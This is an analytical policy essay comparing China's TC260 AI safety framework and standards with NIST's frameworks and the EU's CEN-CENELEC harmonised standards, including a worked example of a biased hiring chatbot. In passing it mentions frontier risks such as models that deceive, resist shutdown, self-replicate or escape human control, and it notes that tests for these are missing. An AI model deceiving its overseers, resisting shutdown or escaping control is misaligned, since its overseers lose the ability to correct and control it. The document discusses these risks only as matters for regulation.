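| Draft practice guide on agent interaction | Open for comment 29 July to 12 August 2026 | Preceded version 3.0 |

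The draft standards system has the clearest connection to the Framework, because TC260 published it four months after version 1.0 to plan the standards that would put the Framework into practice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that the plans included frontier risks. The call for a risk-grading standard is also good evidence for Sheehan and Singer's view, because TC260 issued it ten days after introducing the grading scheme.

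The labelling standard is weaker evidence. It is mandatory and was in the plan, but the Interim Measures had required providers to label generated images and video since 2023, so TC260 would probably have written a standard on labels anyway.

The emergency response guide shows even less, because TC260 is very unlikely to have drafted it in the week after version 2.0 came out. It may have grown out of version 1.0, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks.

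The framework's guidance on agents partly followed other work on the subject, whereas a roadmap would come first. In May 2026, the CAC and other departments issued guidelines asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under these guidelines, users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own, which is close to the wording on human control in version 2.0. Version 2.0 may have influenced the guidelines, though the idea is common in AI policy worldwide. TC260 published its long appendix on agents in September, after it had consulted on the practice guide and after work on the mandatory standard had begun, so the appendix seems to bring together work that was already under way.

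The mandatory standard would matter most to companies, because it would set binding requirements on a subject where the Framework contains only advice. In spring 2026 it was still being drafted, and some participants objected to making it binding.

Geopolitechs read the Framework somewhat differently in September 2025. It observed that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and that yearly updates to the Framework let the agency keep its influence through TC260. On this view the Framework partly replaces regulation, though Geopolitechs also saw version 1.0 as groundwork for more detailed rules. The CAC's proposal for a mandatory agent standard suggests that its caution about binding rules had limits.

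The Framework also has a foreign audience. All three versions have an official English text, and version 3.0 came out shortly before US-China talks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered the release on 23 September 2026 under the title "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". Sheehan and Singer had considered whether version 2.0 was mainly diplomacy and decided it was not, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic event rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later. The same argument applies to version 3.0, which TC260 released at the cybersecurity week in Jinan.

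### Why frontier risks still have no thresholds

The main reason to doubt the roadmap reading is that TC260's most important AI standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has no provision on deception, self-replication or weapons, even though TC260 issued the final text seven months after version 1.0 of the Framework. A company can therefore complete the official chatbot tests without checking whether its model resists shutdown. The Framework also had little influence on the standard's content thresholds, such as the required rate of 90% clean answers, because TC260 had published them in TC260-003 six months before version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer themselves observe that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change.

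The explanation is partly technical, because it is much easier to count bad answers in a sample of 1,000 than to measure how likely a model is to escape. Even some simpler tests are not ready. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre told state television, as 央广网 reports, that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

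But China does have tests for frontier risks. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a benchmark that covers deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260 could add a similar benchmark to the filing procedure, perhaps asking companies at first only to report their results.

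Officials may also not yet consider the risk urgent enough. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In May 2026, an interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the government was still undecided about it.

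In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to "always remain under human control", and TC260 used almost the same words in the fifth principle of version 3.0. Xi also distinguished between inherent and derivative risks, as the Framework does. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* saw this distinction as a possible sign of concern about flaws in model design, but doubted that China's leaders worry about alignment (whether an AI's goals match those of its makers) the way safety researchers abroad do.

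Support from top leaders makes firmer rules more likely, but TC260 has so far moved slowly on catastrophic risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the Framework called for "consensus-based guidelines" on these risks. TC260 repeated the call in 2026, but still listed the guidelines as a subject for study.

The Framework could affect companies even without new standards. In the television interview excerpted in China Daily, Wen said that it is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. The excerpts give no example of a regulator doing so. As a more specific test of whether the Framework is a roadmap, Concordia AI suggests watching whether and when WG9, TC260's working group on AI security, releases an updated AI Safety Standards System. The January 2025 draft of that system was based on version 1.0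 of the Framework, which had neither the risk grading nor the appendix on agents.

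## How does TC260's role differ from that of NIST and CEN-CENELEC?

TC260 writes tests for a regulator that reads the results before a chatbot reaches the public. The United States and the European Union also leave technical detail to specialist bodies, but those bodies have less influence over when a company may release a product. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes advice that a company can ignore unless a law or contract refers to it. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that write European standards, are preparing some for the EU's AI Act. These are also voluntary, but companies that follow them gain a legal advantage.

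| | TC260 | NIST | CEN-CENELEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Its chairman is a deputy director of the CAC | US Department of Commerce | National standards bodies of 34 countries |
| Who drafts | State institutes, universities and companies | NIST staff, with public comment | Experts appointed by national standards bodies |
| Time taken | 8 to 9 months for TC260-003 | 9 months for the Generative AI Profile | Almost 41 months from first request to first cited standard |
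| Level of detail | Sample sizes and pass marks | Suggested actions | Processes, with targets the company sets |
| If a company ignores the text | It must persuade an official before launch that its service is safe | Usually nothing | It must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act |

### How NIST's advice can gain force

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the closest American counterpart to TC260's Framework. NIST published it in January 2023, after more than 240 organisations had commented on drafts. It divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", a company decides who is responsible for AI risks. Under "map", it works out where people will use a system and whom the system could harm. Under "measure", it tests for those harms, and under "manage", it decides what to do about them, which can mean not releasing the system.

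The Generative AI Profile applies this approach to generative AI. President Biden ordered it in October 2023, and NIST finished it 270 days later. It covers 12 risks, including made-up answers and help with building weapons, and suggests just over 200 actions, from which companies can choose the ones that suit them. The Profile was never legally binding, so its legal status did not change when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

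Others can give these documents force. A government agency can write them into a contract, so a supplier that ignores them is in breach. In a negligence case, a plaintiff can present them as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though the court does not have to agree.

State laws also refer to NIST's frameworks. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with the latest version of the Profile or a similar framework. Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a comparable defence to companies that followed the Risk Management Framework, but legislators postponed the law before it took effect. California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they take national standards into account, but does not require them to follow NIST's recommendations.

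Because the Texas law refers to the latest version, NIST can change what the defence requires by revising the Profile. Political influence over NIST therefore matters more than it would if the Profile were purely advisory. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Risk Management Framework.

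NIST's newer work is also voluntary. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, started an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three parts: support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Lawyers at Pillsbury (2026) advised financial firms and others to take part early, before the results influence procurement and supervision. TC260, by contrast, is already drafting a mandatory standard on agents.

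CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, including agents, and asked for comments by 18 December. The taxonomy gives people who write standards and guides a common vocabulary, but it doesn't set a pass-or-fail test for products.

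*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a US government project that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. This could allow fairer comparisons than TC260's system, in which each provider writes its own questions, but companies do not need a good NIST grade to launch a model. China's test for chatbots is publicly available, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most powerful ones, in August 2026 without releasing it publicly.

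### How a European standard gains legal effect

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control a safety component in a machine. The Act requires these systems to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight, among other things. Harmonised standards are meant to tell companies how to meet these requirements.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process with a formal request, which CEN and CENELEC may decline. It sent the first one in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it two years later. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), asks for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts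 come from companies, universities, public authorities, consumer groups and trade unions.

The European Commission follows this work closely but does not write the standards. In a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but have no vote. Once CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

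The citation gives the standard its legal effect. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system that follows a cited standard meets the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must disprove conformity if they think the system breaks the law.

A Chinese provider that passes every TC260 test has good reason to expect that the CAC will accept its filing, but neither the Interim Measures nor TC260's text requires the CAC to presume that the service is safe.

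European companies can also use other methods. A draft of the first AI Act standard, EN 18286, available in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists four options that a company may combine:

- a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal
- common specifications, which the Commission can adopt itself
- another standard
- a different technical specification or solution, including one the company develops

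As an example of the last option, the draft describes a maker of fall detectors that develops its own method from a detailed risk assessment. Such a company can comply fully with the Act, but it has to prove this without the presumption. The fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover are for breaching the Act's high-risk duties, not for ignoring a standard.

### Europe's delays

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline of April 2025 and then a new deadline of August 2025. The Commission set the second deadline only ten weeks in advance, after the organisations had told Euronews (2025) that the work would continue into 2026.

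In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up JTC 21's work on standards. Drafts normally go through a public consultation, called the Enquiry, and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that JTC 21 could skip the vote if the Enquiry had a positive outcome, and would address any comments in the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC called this measure exceptional and temporary.

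CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers quality management, the procedures and records a company uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the law. It was still the only harmonised standard for the Act on 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament updated its research note *AI Act* (2025). A list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité shows standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity still in development. For now, a company that follows the harmonised standard can be presumed to meet the Act's requirements on quality management, but not those on accuracy or security.

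In May 2026, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, postponed the law's high-risk duties, partly because the standards were missing. The duties for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In China, by contrast, the Interim Measures had already been in force for more than six months when TC260 published its tests.

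### One test under all three systems

The difference in detail is easiest to see with an example. Suppose a company has developed a chatbot, open to any job seeker, that interviews and scores applicants. The company asks it 1,000 test questions. Sixty of the answers discriminate against women or older applicants, and the other 940 are harmless.

In China, the chatbot's score of 94% clears TC260's 90% threshold for clean answers. The company would still have to pass the other tests, but it would not have to improve this score.

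In the United States, the result depends on whether the company has set a threshold and how high it is. NIST's Profile suggests using suitable benchmarks to measure bias and hateful content in a model's output, and recording the benchmarks' limitations. It also suggests setting minimum thresholds and checking them before deciding on a release, but it does not say what they should be. A company would hold the chatbot back if it had chosen 99%, but release it if it had chosen 90%. If it had set no threshold, it would not violate anything NIST can enforce.

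In Europe, a chatbot that scores job applicants is a high-risk system. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to test the chatbot before release, using metrics and thresholds defined in advance and suited to its purpose. Under the draft of EN 18286, the provider also sets its own measurable objectives. To check that it has controlled risks to people's rights, the provider can consult those affected, run tests in real conditions or ask independent experts to review the system. It would probably struggle to defend a threshold that allowed the chatbot to discriminate in 6% of its answers.

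All three systems encourage or require a company to have a threshold, but only TC260 chooses the number. A fixed number is not necessarily stricter. TC260 applies the same limit to a hiring tool as to a chatbot that writes poems, and in this case it allows a product that a careful European company should reject. The advantage of a fixed number is that two officials who see the same result should reach the same conclusion. Under the European approach, they could disagree about which threshold suits the purpose. For hiring tools, they would also normally see the test only after launch, because the company carries out the assessment itself.

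JTC 21 may set some numbers later. In its 2025 request, the Commission asked for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable and, where justified, ways to measure the accuracy of certain systems against defined levels. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of their main concerns was how detailed the technical requirements were.

The example would be different for a general-purpose chatbot such as DeepSeek, the main kind of product TC260's tests are for. Such a chatbot is not automatically high-risk in Europe, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose models. The Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

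### Is it better to be close to the regulator?

NIST was about as fast as TC260 in writing its Generative AI Profile, even though it is not a regulator and does not answer to one. TC260's closeness to the CAC may therefore not explain its speed, although NIST had an easier task because it did not have to get anyone to agree on a pass mark. CEN and CENELEC have been slower because they need agreement among many national bodies and have to write standards that match the EU AI Act article by article.

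TC260 and CEN-CENELEC have both saved time by leaving out steps that give outsiders a say. TC260 skipped the open call for drafters, and CEN and CENELEC made the formal vote optional. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed changes to European standardisation meant to speed it up and give smaller companies more representation (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026), but it may be hard to do both.

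TC260's standards are probably more precise largely because it is close to the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). CAC officials need a way to compare the reports they receive, whereas NIST has no filings to judge. European authorities will mostly inspect products already on the market, so they can examine each product's purpose in more detail.

TC260 has little independence from the regulator that uses its tests. The regulator's deputy director chairs the committee, so it is unlikely to publish a standard that the regulator dislikes. However, more independence would not remove the political content rules. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers to uphold core socialist values, so any committee that wrote tests for the Measures would have to cover them. The European Commission also gives its standards bodies values to follow, including fundamental rights,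 democracy and the rule of law. But many of TC260's political items protect the state from criticism, while the European values are supposed to protect people, including from the state.

European standard-setting may have the opposite problem, with companies having too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. The Commission replied that, in a JTC 21 survey, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities and academia or were independent. This is only moderately reassuring, because the survey did not measure how much influence each expert had, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients.

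Outsiders cannot easily check the professional affiliations of CEN-CENELEC's experts, because the Commission says it has no access to them and CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing them. TC260, though close to the state, named the organisations that drafted TC260-003. The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026), but she asked the Commission for more transparency, a request her office announced two days later (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

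Foreign companies have more reason to object to the Chinese system. They had little part in drafting TC260-003, and its political tests require work of no use to them elsewhere. Apple's filing shows that they can complete the process, but not how much work or money this takes. European rules also create some extra work for them. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, did not satisfy the Act's rules on quality management, partly because it uses a different concept of risk. A company that follows the standard therefore cannot rely on it alone.

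A defender of TC260 could reply that it is unfair to single out China, because all three systems let technical bodies fill in what the law leaves open. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to delegation itself. Legislators cannot write a test for every kind of AI system, and in Europe the work of private bodies can decide who has to prove what in a dispute.

It is a weaker reply to someone who worries about how a company or citizen can challenge the result. The EU's Court of Justice treats cited harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest justified disclosing them. The European Parliament and member states can also formally object to a standard, after which the Commission may restrict or withdraw its citation. In the United States, a company can usually decline NIST's advice. A Chinese provider can argue with the official who reads its report,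 but it has no published refusals to compare its case with.
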